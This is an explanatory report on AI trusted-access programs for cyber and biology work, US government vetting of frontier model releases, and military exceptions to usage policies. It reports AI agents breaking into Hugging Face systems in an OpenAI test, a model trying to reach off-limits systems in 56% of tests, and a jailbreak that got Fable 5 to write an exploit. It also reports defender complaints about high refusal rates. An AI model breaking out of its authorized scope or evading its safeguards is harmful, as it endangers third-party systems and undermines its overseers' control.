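Approved uses cover work that the customer's own personnel do for "legitimate, defensive, and authorized security purposes", not just the project described in the application. A firm that applied to analyze malware and later started testing its own network would still be within the approved uses, although it might have to report the change.

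The terms also prohibit "cyber abuse", which includes malware, exploitation, credential theft and lateral movement (going from one machine to the next inside a network). They exempt malware analysis, authorized testing and other defensive work, provided it causes no real-world harm and doesn't target live systems without authorization. Most of the listed restrictions are therefore conditional, usually on the system owner's consent. OpenAI may ask for more documents at any time, but the terms don't require a customer to show it that consent before each test.

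OpenAI approves specific credentials, namely an organization's ID, its API keys and the IDs of individual users. The customer may give access only to staff with a valid need, and may not share or sell that access without OpenAI's written consent. The customer must report suspected unauthorized use immediately and is responsible for everything anyone does with the credentials.

OpenAI can suspend or terminate access "in its sole discretion" and without a refund. It can also make continued access depend on new requirements. The terms don't require it to give notice or reasons, or to hear the customer's side first. OpenAI doesn't need a breach to end someone's participation, so the strict reporting rules matter less than they seem to.

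The indemnity may be the strongest clause. If someone uses the approved credentials to break the terms and harms a third party, the customer pays the damages and legal fees, and the usual limits on its liability do not apply. The clause covers "any use", which appears to include use by someone who stole a key. This gives customers a strong reason to protect their keys and shifts to them part of OpenAI's cost of approving the wrong applicant. But a two-person firm can't pay the damages from an attack on a hospital, so the indemnity doesn't replace careful vetting of small customers.

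It might also cover damage that no person intended. During an OpenAI test of hacking ability earlier in 2026, AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The safeguards OpenAI uses in its public products were off. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a later experiment based on that incident. GPT-5.6 Sol, again without those safeguards, tried to get into off-limits systems in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did.

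Vetting a tester doesn't ensure that the tester's AI agent will stay within the client's systems. In August OpenAI advised participants to run agents in isolated environments and strongly encouraged them to let software review risky actions, but it required neither for access. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes the November model as trained to stay within the scope that researchers set.

Extra terms for government users limit their access to defensive work for an approved government mission or for infrastructure that a government has validated as needing protection, and exclude "offensive operations". Contractors may use this access only for that work, not to secure their own companies.

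### From the February pilot to the autumn rules

The February pilot accompanied GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI called its most cyber-capable model so far. OpenAI expected other developers to offer similar models soon, some of them free to download, and wanted defenders to have its best tools first. The Next Web's *OpenAI opens its cybersecurity model to thousands of defenders* describes three ways to get access. Individuals could verify their identity online, companies could request access through their OpenAI representative, and researchers who needed the most permissive models could apply for an invitation-only tier.

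On April 14 OpenAI announced that it was expanding the program to "thousands" of individuals and hundreds of teams. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) also introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, which could help analysts examine a compiled program without its source code and was available only to customers in the highest tiers. Willison (2026), a software developer and blogger, found the announcement "difficult to follow" and noted that individuals verified themselves with a photo of a government ID.

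By June the program had three levels: GPT-5.5 with standard safeguards, the same model with adjusted safeguards, and GPT-5.5-Cyber. OpenAI announced the full version of GPT-5.5-Cyber on June 22 (*Daybreak*, 2026).

Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* reported that the August tiers followed complaints from defenders about high refusal rates across the leading AI models. OpenAI also brought Blue and Red to Amazon's cloud, according to its *Daybreak models are now available on AWS* (2026). In April, OpenAI had warned that access through other companies' platforms might come with limits because it could see less about who was using a model there and why. Amazon's customers still need OpenAI's approval.

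In September OpenAI became more cautious with its newest model, Astra, rating it "Critical" for cybersecurity, the highest risk level and one it had never given a model before. The rating means that, with the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without human guidance. OpenAI gave a small group of testers access to Astra's advanced cyber abilities and planned to extend access through Blue later. By late November Astra was refusing fewer requests from Red customers, but not from Blue customers.

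OpenAI accepted that this would delay some legitimate work. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, agencies and businesses would have less help fixing weaknesses during a wave of AI-assisted attacks.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that Astra refuses a wider range of dual-use requests from users flagged as potentially high risk than from users with standard access. Neither this overview nor *Path to Astra* explains how OpenAI decides whom to flag, or how someone flagged by mistake could get the error corrected. That person may not know that other users get different answers.

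On the day OpenAI released Astra, its *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* committed $1 billion to subsidized access, training and support for organizations that protect essential services. This could help schools and water utilities, which would get access last under a scheme based on security maturity, but a subsidy doesn't help applicants pass the vetting.

That autumn, individual members also had to add a hardware security key or lose access. OpenAI first set the deadline for September 1, then moved it to October 1. A passkey stored on a phone or in a password manager doesn't qualify. Like Anthropic's stricter sign-in rules, the requirement should reduce leakage, but some honest users couldn't comply. The required security setting isn't available on employer-managed accounts. In the forum thread *Trusted Access for Cyber Failed Verification after Persona verification*, a member since April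 wrote that support had told them to switch to a personal account for this reason, and that OpenAI then refused to verify the new account. This is an anecdote, and OpenAI's side is not public.

### Client work and exceptions for individuals

OpenAI allows participants to test systems they do not own if they have explicit permission. But its onboarding guide excludes "externally offered security services" from ordinary approval, so Red may not be enough for a firm that sells penetration tests, even if a client has signed a contract for a test of its mail server. Ordinary participants can test their own systems, and perhaps those of a supplier that agrees to it.

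A separate partner program offers a way around this restriction. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) names consultancies such as Accenture and PwC, testing specialists such as NCC Group and SpecterOps, and security vendors such as CrowdStrike. Partners can use Blue or Red for client work and build the models into products. Clients receive the service without direct access to the model.

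This change is a revision because OpenAI announced it openly and gave a reason. OpenAI said too many defenders still lack access to frontier models that could help them fix serious flaws. The strictness of the new rule is less clear. OpenAI lists identity checks, a defined scope for each test, logging, monitoring and human oversight as safeguards that engagements "can include", depending on the work, but it identifies none that every partner must use. Smaller firms may ask to join, but the announcement contains no admission criteria.

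For individuals, however, access to Red narrowed. On August 10 OpenAI offered both tiers to approved individuals and organizations. By late November it accepted only businesses for Red, adding that "some individuals may have access as an exception", though nobody could apply for the exception. These individuals may have been approved under the August rules and allowed to keep their access, which would be an ordinary transitional arrangement. But if OpenAI is still adding individuals, it is choosing them by criteria that outsiders can't see. The help page doesn't state which is true or why OpenAI stopped accepting other individuals.

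Daybreak approvals have no published end date, but some customers' approvals become less useful as models age. A Red organization must pass another review to use GPT-6 Cyber, and OpenAI will remove GPT-5.5-Cyber from the API on February 1, 2027. New models only partly substitute for renewal, because every Red organization qualified for GPT-5.6 Cyber without a review specific to that model.

### Biology access

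Trusted Access for Biology Research reduces friction on OpenAI's general-purpose models for approved life-science work. It has no route for individuals. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* requires a research purpose consistent with the applicant's institutional mission, and the person applying must have authority to represent the institution. The main differences from the cybersecurity terms are these:

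| | Cybersecurity | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | Individuals (Blue only) and organizations | Organizations only |
| Permitted work | Any legitimate, defensive and authorized security work | Institutionally authorized research described in the approved application |
| Controls on insiders | Access only for staff with a valid need | Misconduct reporting channels, access reviews, separation of duties, background checks where appropriate |
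| Person responsible | None named | A named lead who watches for insider threats and oversees access |
| Reporting an incident | Immediately | Within 24 hours |

The biology program defines permitted work more narrowly than the cybersecurity program. A lab that described vaccine research in its application can't switch to a different kind of experiment and rely on a general definition of legitimate biology. A 24-hour reporting deadline is easier to enforce than a requirement to report "immediately", though the latter sounds stricter. The biology reporting rule also covers any violation of the terms, so a lab must report misuse by its own staff even if no outsider gained access.

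Applicants attest on the form that they have the insider controls. A university can truthfully attest that it has a misconduct hotline, but this doesn't show that anyone would use it to report a colleague's prompts. OpenAI can ask for evidence before and after approval. As in the cybersecurity program, OpenAI can end access at its sole discretion, and the customer must indemnify OpenAI.

The second program covers GPT-Rosalind, a family of OpenAI models built for life-science research. In *Request access*, OpenAI asks for legitimate research with "clear public benefit", good governance, tight control over who uses the model, and prompt removal of access for staff who no longer need it. The public-benefit test requires OpenAI to judge the research itself, not only whether the applicant is a real institution.

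GPT-Rosalind has two tiers. Rosalind Discovery is for everyday work such as reviewing literature, analyzing data and planning experiments. Rosalind Research is for "frontier biological work" and includes the stronger GPT-6 Rosalind Research model.

Approval is narrow. According to OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*, Discovery approval doesn't grant Research access, and approval for a different Rosalind model doesn't by itself grant access to GPT-6 Rosalind in the API. Approval for a ChatGPT workspace doesn't cover a separate API organization, and approval for one university lab doesn't extend to the university's other labs. These limits are useful because they prevent a lab that passed review for reading papers from using the same approval to get frontier models.

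After an institution's application passes review, a verified owner or administrator must accept the terms and authorize activation. Enterprise customers then get a two-week preview of GPT-6 Rosalind Research, during which it stays off unless an administrator enables it. Labs at US universities can apply through their lead researcher, but that route doesn't include API access. Both tiers permit only internal work.

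OpenAI monitors Discovery users more strictly than Research users, so an institution that passes the extra vetting for Research gets less scrutiny as well as stronger models. OpenAI doesn't explain the difference, though Research users may do so much sensitive work that constant alerts would be useless. Detecting a dishonest scientist in the Research tier therefore depends more on the institution, and so on whether the person it made responsible for insider threats does the job.

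### Why the biology conditions are stricter

OpenAI doesn't explain why it asks for more in biology, but the reasons may lie in how biologists work. Laboratory biology usually requires a building, equipment and an employer, while people working alone do plenty of good security research. Requiring an institution therefore excludes fewer legitimate biologists than it would security researchers, though it does exclude independent computational biologists who need only a laptop. US institutions also already review some experiments with dangerous pathogens.

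Consent also matters less in biology than in cybersecurity. If the owner of a mail server agrees to an attack on it, the main objection disappears. Nobody can give equivalent consent to the release of a pathogen, because it could spread to people who never agreed. Approval therefore has to depend more on the institution's purpose and supervision.

The harm from a mistaken approval may also be harder to undo in biology than in cybersecurity. After a cyberattack, a company can often patch the flaw and restore its files from a backup, although people may suffer badly in the meantime. A pathogen may be impossible to contain once it spreads, which is a good reason to worry about a single dishonest employee even in a reputable lab.

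These differences justify stricter conditions for biology, but they don't explain why the cybersecurity terms don't require a named overseer. A Red customer may have dozens of staff using a model that completed nearly every advanced request in OpenAI's test, and one of them could misuse it, just as a scientist could misuse Rosalind. Appointing someone to review their access would be a small burden and wouldn't exclude freelancers, who can't apply for Red anyway.

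### Objective criteria and unexplained refusals

OpenAI defends Daybreak mainly by arguing that it shouldn't "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". In April it promised clear, objective criteria, such as identity checks, and more automation over time. Staff who choose participants by hand would tend to favor famous companies and existing customers, and they couldn't process thousands of applications quickly. OpenAI also argued that attackers were already experimenting with AI, so defenders were at risk while they waited.

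This is a good argument against running the program by invitation alone, but a valid passport doesn't show what its holder intends to do. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* states that its measures are "not expected to prevent all potential misuse", and OpenAI relies on other safeguards as well.

Some of the criteria are subjective. For example, OpenAI considers an applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". Reviewers could easily disagree about whether a hobbyist who finds flaws in cheap routers meets that test, and the wording seems to favor applicants with many customers.

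To get access to Daybreak, an individual must be at least 18, have an eligible paid plan, own a suitable security key and be in a region where Daybreak is available. OpenAI doesn't disclose the checks behind the final decision, and according to its troubleshooting guide, support staff cannot give details of them or override a refusal. Some users can try again, but the guide describes no appeal to a second reviewer.

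User reports suggest how this can go wrong, though they are anecdotes from people with a reason to complain. In the forum thread *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a security researcher whom Anthropic had approved passed Persona's identity check, but OpenAI still rejected the application. The error message read "couldn't be verified or your account is ineligible", without specifying which, and the researcher suspected a software fault instead. Support replied that verification "does not support retries or appeals", although the page had included an instruction to retry. A teammate got access after trying several devices.

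In August several users lost access that OpenAI had already approved. One, writing in *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue* (2026), had used the program for more than a month. Support blamed a technical issue and told the user to reapply, but OpenAI then found them ineligible. Another user, in *Trusted Access for Cyber disappeared from my account*, reported losing access one day after the welcome email. Both accounts are anecdotal, but OpenAI confirms in its troubleshooting guide that it "corrected a technical issue in our verification process" and removed access from the affected Blue accounts. OpenAI apologizes and invites those users to reapply under the current requirements, but does not guarantee approval.

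The guide doesn't make clear what the error was. OpenAI may have removed people who were entitled to stay, or it may have removed people whom the error had let in without proper verification. The second reading fits the wording better and would explain why OpenAI didn't simply restore everyone. It would also mean that an automated, objective process had approved people it shouldn't have, and the guide doesn't state how many.

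OpenAI has a reason to keep some checks secret, since a detailed explanation of a rejection would help criminals pass on their next attempt. It could still tell applicants whether the problem was their identity documents, their region, their account or a judgment about risk. Naming any of the first three would reveal little about the checks, and honest applicants could often fix the problem. For a judgment about risk, a second reviewer could look at the file without revealing its contents to the applicant. Anthropic doesn't currently promise such a review either.

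OpenAI's help pages, application forms and participant terms don't give figures on denials, revocations or detected misuse in any of these programs, or say how many individuals have Red as an exception. In its April announcement, OpenAI used "thousands" to describe the scale it was moving toward, and did not break the figure down by tier. Without the number of applications, nobody outside the company can tell whether it refuses 1% of applicants or half.

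## US government approval of who may use the strongest models

For a few weeks in the summer of 2026, the US government decided which customers could use the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Officials approved customers by name, under criteria they did not publish. The restrictions began ten days after President Trump signed an order that disclaimed any mandatory licensing of AI models.

### The order of June 2

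Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), concerns "covered frontier models", meaning models whose hacking abilities reach a certain threshold. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses a classified testing process to decide which models qualify.

The order gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under the framework, a developer could ask whether its model was covered and give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners". It could also work with the government to choose those partners. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm, notes that a draft from May had allowed 90 days of government access, while some industry officials wanted 14.

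Trusted partners get early access to "promote secure innovation" and to protect critical infrastructure. The order contains no other test for choosing them. It includes a disclaimer that nothing in its section on frontier models authorizes a mandatory license or preclearance for releasing a model. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) warned that companies could still come to feel bound by the review periods and the partner tier.

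### Fable 5 and Mythos 5 go offline

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to Glasswing partners on June 9. On the evening of June 12, it received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it, until further notice, to get a license before giving either model to any foreign national anywhere. Export law treats sharing controlled technology with a foreigner inside the United States as an export, so the rule also covered immigrants and Anthropic's own foreign staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

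The letter threatened criminal and civil penalties but did little to explain the danger. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that Lutnick cited the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries would get the models. News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg story, reports that he did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. Both reports can be right if the letter named a kind of risk without giving evidence for it. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the company was given evidence verbally.

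The evidence concerned a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model so that its safeguards fail. Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and write code that exploited one of them. According to the administration's account in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Amazon raised the problem and Anthropic failed to respond seriously. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) says officials also worried that Anthropic had shared Mythos with partners too closely linked to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications company.

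A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had helped test Fable 5 before its release and had approved it, though any such approval lasted three days.

### Two lists of approved customers

Lutnick's letter explained how Anthropic could apply for a license, but accounts of the following two weeks describe almost daily negotiations instead. In a new letter on June 26, Lutnick dropped the Mythos 5 license requirement for organizations listed in an annex and for their foreign employees. Semafor reported that the list covered more than 100 US institutions, including companies and government agencies. Lutnick had determined that "appropriate safeguards" were in place, and Anthropic had committed to work with the government on standards and releases. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time".

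Fable 5 stayed blocked, so Mythos, the more dangerous model, came back first. That order made some sense, because the government could vet every organization that used Mythos, whereas Fable 5 was for the general public and its safety depended on the filters that Amazon's researchers had got past.

On the same day, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol to about 20 customers. It had planned a general release, but the White House's cybersecurity and science policy offices asked for a staggered one, Quartz (2026) reported. OpenAI did not name the customers, but publicly described them as partners "whose participation has been shared with the government". Chief executive Sam Altman was more direct in a memo to staff, writing that the government would be "approving access customer by customer", according to The Information.

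OpenAI complied but said it didn't believe "this kind of government access process should become the long-term default", because the process kept the best tools from companies, cyber defenders and foreign partners who needed them. It called the preview the strongest path to a broad release within weeks. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI was also helping the administration develop a "repeatable process for future model releases". So OpenAI seems to have objected to officials picking customers one at a time, not to government review itself.

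### The price of lifting the controls

On June 30 Lutnick withdrew the license requirement for both models. *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026) lists the commitments the letter relied on. Anthropic would look for and report security risks, disclose malicious activity involving either model, and work with the government on release protocols for current and future models. Commerce could bring the requirement back if Anthropic failed to meet these commitments or if circumstances changed.

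Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a new filter that blocks the technique from Amazon's report more than 99% of the time but also flags harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. The company promised the government earlier access to future models and their safeguards, as well as dedicated staff and a share of its computing power. Fable 5 returned on July 1.

GPT-5.6 became generally available on July 9, after OpenAI said that US government leaders had given it a green light. Fortune (2026) reported that Altman described a "collaborative back and forth" with Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) reported that a White House official disputed that the administration had given any approval or clearance, saying that a company does not need any.

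### Voluntary in law

The White House official may have been right about the law, since no published order required OpenAI to wait. But OpenAI had just seen the Commerce Department force a competitor's best models off the market, so it had good reason to treat a request to wait as binding.

On a literal reading, the action against Anthropic contradicts the June order less starkly than the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* claims. The disclaimer covers only what the order's section on frontier models authorizes, and another clause leaves agencies' existing legal powers alone. Lutnick acted under one of those powers, granted by the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The disclaimer therefore never protected developers from a license requirement imposed under a different law, although many readers probably thought it did.

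It is unclear whether the 2018 law allowed the directive. An export control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used this power before. Others pointed out that customers normally use AI models remotely, on the developer's computers, and that export rules do not control remote access. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo, four members of Congress, two from each party, asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice process that the law requires before the government identifies an emerging technology to control.

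### The security case and its critics

The administration's best argument is that it had to act quickly. Anthropic itself had warned that Mythos was unusually good at finding flaws that attackers could use, and Fable 5 was the same model with filters. If someone had found a way past the filters, officials could not know at first how far the bypass went. A two-week pause does much less harm than an attack on a power grid, and publishing the full reasons might have taught others the technique. Commerce spokesman Benno Kass cited the two-week turnaround as proof that the department could protect security without giving up America's lead in AI.

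The evidence that has come out since favors the critics, though much of it comes from Anthropic. In Anthropic's tests, older and weaker models, including GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws that Fable 5 had found, and every model tested could write the same exploit. If these results are right, blocking Fable 5 did almost nothing to stop attackers, who could use another model, but it took the tool away from defenders.

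Independent specialists mostly agreed. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking the administration to lift the restrictions. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research and said almost nobody in the field saw a factual basis for the action, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026), an Associated Press story. The government may have had classified evidence about foreign intelligence services that these specialists had not seen, but such evidence would be a better reason to vet Mythos partners more tightly than to cut off every foreign user of Fable.

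Few of the critics argued that the government should have no such power. Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases under a transparent process set by statute. The Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank, accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions with mandatory disclosure and access to the courts. It gives the hypothetical example of an administration that, without public rules, makes one party's national committee a trusted partner before an election and leaves out the other's. The worry about favoritism is stronger because Anthropic was already in a legal fight with the Pentagon.

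### The framework of August

The White House finished the framework by its deadline at the start of August and showed it to invited companies on August 4. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. The order requires secrecy only for the testing process, but a White House official told Axios that officials would not necessarily "broadcast" the framework to everyone just because it was unclassified (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*).

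Most of what outsiders know about this approval process comes from leaks. According to Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework*, the framework covers closed models, which only the developer can distribute, if they have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, but it does not clearly define either condition. During the 30-day review, the model is kept in a high-security environment, with limits on which employees can use it and detailed logs of who does. Several officials take part in the review, and no single office is in charge. Officials encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release, which makes the tests more realistic but leaves less time to fix any problems found.

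The framework leaves out open models, which anyone can download and run. The government could hardly control who uses an open model once it is out, so a review before release would matter more for open models than for closed ones. As open models improve, approving the customers of closed models will keep dangerous abilities from fewer people.

Keeping the tests classified is reasonable, because a developer that knew them could train a model to score just below the threshold. It is less clear why the rules for choosing trusted partners need to be classified too. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* reported that it was unclear who the partners would be, or whether foreign governments could qualify. In September The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* called membership one of the most sought-after privileges in corporate America.

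That month, a coalition of groups from the left and right asked for the framework to be published. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, points out that only the big companies have read the rules. A smaller developer can ask the government whether its model is covered, but it has to build much of the model before getting an answer. The framework was still unpublished on October 13, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what remained unknown, including which models the framework covers. Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress article.

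### Gold Eagle

The June order also created a clearinghouse for software flaws, which the White House launched on July 14 as Gold Eagle. It collects reports of flaws from government and industry, ranks them and coordinates repairs. It has no reported role in deciding who may use a model, and it cannot order a company to fix a flaw. At the launch, the administration did not say which agency would run it or how it would protect the data, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026). The missing detail on data protection is a serious gap because a list of unrepaired flaws would be valuable to attackers.

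Experts interviewed for *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) said the government's promises were overblown, although the clearinghouse could help organizations decide what to patch first. If it works, access to the strongest models could also matter less, because a water utility that receives a tested patch doesn't need Mythos to find the flaw. Participation is voluntary under the order, but Anthropic promised to take part on the same day that Commerce lifted the controls, so it is again hard to tell whether the company acted voluntarily or as part of a settlement.

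### What a customer could find out

A security firm that wanted Mythos 5 in late June could read in the press that Commerce had approved more than 100 institutions, but the names were in an annex to a private letter. Neither the quoted parts of the letters nor the companies' statements mention an application form for customers, a list of criteria or a deadline for a decision. A firm missing from the list could not tell whether officials had rejected it or never considered it. Anthropic's own program also has gaps, but it lists the documents applicants should submit.

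*What Should Be Done* (2026), which the Foundation for American Innovation published the same day as the two lists, argues that, beyond the secrecy, even the administration didn't know what safety standards would make it comfortable with a broad release. The Foundation leans right, so this complaint did not come only from the president's opponents. If it is correct, the administration could not have published its criteria, because officials were still working them out.

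It was also unclear who made the final decision. Lutnick signed the letters to Anthropic, two White House offices made the request to OpenAI, and Altman negotiated with two cabinet secretaries. The House members asked Lutnick who decides whether to restore access and what criteria that person would use.

The developers could argue their case in person, but their customers had no reported way to appeal. The June order creates no right that anyone can enforce in court against the government, although it doesn't cancel rights under other laws. Zvi's *The Once And Future Fable #5* quotes Dean Ball, a policy analyst, who thought the dispute would end up in court as a free speech question and asked who besides the AI companies would have standing to sue.

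### Whether the June measures ended

US officials told Anthropic that the restrictions on Fable 5 would end once the company had dealt with their security concerns, according to Fortune (2026). They lifted the restrictions within 18 days, and OpenAI's limited preview of GPT-5.6 lasted 13 days. The government did not hold on to the customer lists indefinitely in either case.

Mythos took longer. On June 30, although the license requirement behind government approval was gone, Anthropic was still coordinating with the government on which other Glasswing partners could have the model. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported that Anthropic limited Mythos 5.1 to vetted partners in September. In October Anthropic opened that model to applicants in all three of its own tiers. By December it described the government as taking part in reviews only for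 Specialized Access, the least restricted tier. The government's part in choosing Mythos users therefore seems to have shrunk a great deal, but it has not disappeared.

The government can still restrict a release. Commerce can reimpose the license requirement, Anthropic's commitments extend to future models, and the framework provides for a review before each covered release. None of these has a published end date. In June the government stepped in after a report about one model, but under the framework it can review every covered model whose developer takes part, whether or not anyone has found a problem.

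The limit most likely to erode here is the one on the government. Under the published rule, developers still don't need permission to release a model. If they wait for officials to agree anyway, and everyone comes to see that as normal, the country will have a licensing system that nobody openly decided to create. Lee (2026), in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, thought it had one by the end of June.

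The events since then are harder to interpret. A restricted release doesn't prove that the government asked for the restrictions, since OpenAI limited Astra's cyber abilities in September after its own risk rating. The best evidence that the system is voluntary would be a developer that declined a review, released a covered model and suffered no consequences. A public log of the models reviewed, with dates and any changes the government requested, would also help, and needn't reveal the classified tests.

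## Military and intelligence exceptions to AI companies' usage policies

An AI company's usage policy lists what its customers may not do with its models. The policy is part of a contract, so the company can agree on different terms with one customer without changing the public version. Anthropic did this for US national security agencies in 2024, and two years later the Pentagon tried to force it to give up the remaining limits. OpenAI and Google instead rewrote their published rules.

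### Anthropic's exceptions of 2024

Anthropic's *Expanding access to Claude for government* announced "contractual exceptions" for selected government agencies. These agencies could use Claude for legally authorized analysis of foreign intelligence, for example to combat human trafficking, uncover covert influence or sabotage campaigns, or warn of military activity early enough for diplomacy to prevent it. Anthropic kept its bans on disinformation campaigns, censorship, malicious cyber operations and the design or use of weapons. The exceptions covered only models at AI Safety Level 2, a low level on Anthropic's scale of risk, and the company promised to evaluate its partnerships regularly.

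Anthropic's general usage policy allows such exceptions through a clause reproduced in ConductAtlas' compliance guide, *Anthropic Usage Policy*. Anthropic may tailor its restrictions to a government customer's "public mission and legal authorities" if, "in Anthropic's judgment", the contract and the safeguards are adequate to mitigate the harms. Anthropic therefore decides whether its own sales are safe, and ConductAtlas notes that the public has no way to learn which exceptions Anthropic has granted.

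In the same policy, Anthropic points security testers and life scientists to programs with eligibility criteria and an application process, but the clause for governments has neither.

### From analysis to offensive operations

By January 2026, the version of the policy for Pentagon work also allowed offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In 2024, Anthropic had listed malicious cyber operations among the uses that were still banned. Anthropic could argue that a lawful military operation isn't malicious, but few readers of the 2024 announcement would have guessed that the exceptions might later cover hacking by the US military.

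The rules for ordinary customers became more explicit over the same period. Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025) added a section on prohibited attacks on computers, networks and infrastructure.

Someone at Anthropic must have agreed to the new military terms, so they didn't arise from gradual drift among reviewers. But Anthropic doesn't seem to have publicly announced or explained the change, and the court's account doesn't give a date for it. Of Anthropic's dealings with the Pentagon, this comes closest to erosion, because the company privately narrowed a prohibition it had listed publicly.

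Anthropic also had little ability to check how the military used its models. Since March 2025 the Pentagon has used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers, on other companies' platforms. A monitoring system gives prompts a risk score, but Anthropic can't see the scores and the system can't block anything. The California court called the usage policy for this work "a purely contractual limit", because Anthropic could not enforce it technically and had no direct view of what the military did with Claude. By contrast, firms in Anthropic's cybersecurity program normally have to accept prompt storage and human review. Such monitoring is difficult for classified work, so Anthropic would probably learn of a violation only if somebody told it.

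For a while the arrangement suited both sides. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million. When it announced the agreement, Anthropic listed "strict usage policies" among the reasons Claude was suited to sensitive national security work.

### The demand for "all lawful uses"

In fall 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon began to discuss putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every usage restriction and let the department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop all the restrictions except those on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon selects and attacks targets without a human decision. On January 9, 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered officials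 to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services.

Anthropic had different reasons for its limits on autonomous warfare and surveillance. It thought Claude could not yet handle autonomous warfare reliably enough, given how grave a mistake could be. On surveillance, chief executive Dario Amodei argued that AI makes things possible that existing law "was not written to address". Better models could remove the objection to autonomous weapons, but they would strengthen the one about surveillance. A promise to obey the law doesn't resolve the surveillance objection, because the objection is that the law is out of date.

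Hegseth met Amodei on February 24 and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. Anthropic had until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept. If it refused, Hegseth would designate it a supply chain risk, a label that lets the government exclude a supplier from its systems on security grounds. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to provide Claude without the restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since one implies that Anthropic is a danger and the other that it is indispensable. Amodei refused publicly on February 26.

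The Pentagon also accused Anthropic of wanting to approve exceptions during operations. Under Secretary Emil Michael declared in March that, at a meeting on December 4, 2025, Anthropic's leaders had said the military would have to call the company in real time for permission to cross one of its red lines. If so, the two limits were conditional at that point rather than categorical. This would be a poor exception process, because an officer under fire can't wait while a company deliberates. But Michael gave this account during the litigation, and the court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any say over operations beyond the usage policy. Amodei had written in February that the company had never tried to limit use "in an ad hoc manner".

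### The two designations

On February 27 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months for some agencies to phase it out. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Formal designations followed on March 3, under two laws with different definitions of supply chain risk:

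- A law from 2010, known as section 3252, concerns the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system.
- The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 concerns the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it so as to deny or disrupt its function.

Challenges under the 2018 law must go to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, so Anthropic had to sue in two places. The government's lawyers soon retreated from Hegseth's broadest claim. According to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, the lawyers told the California court that military contractors could keep using Claude for other work.

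Some officials didn't behave as if Anthropic were dangerous. The day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei about a draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here". In April, senior White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos, and according to news reports, the National Security Agency was already deploying it.

### The court rulings of August and September

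A court in California temporarily blocked the section 3252 designation on March 26, according to Anthropic's brief to the D.C. Circuit (Anthropic, 2026). The D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other designation. Its April 8 order, quoted in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against the prospect of judges managing how the military buys AI during a war.

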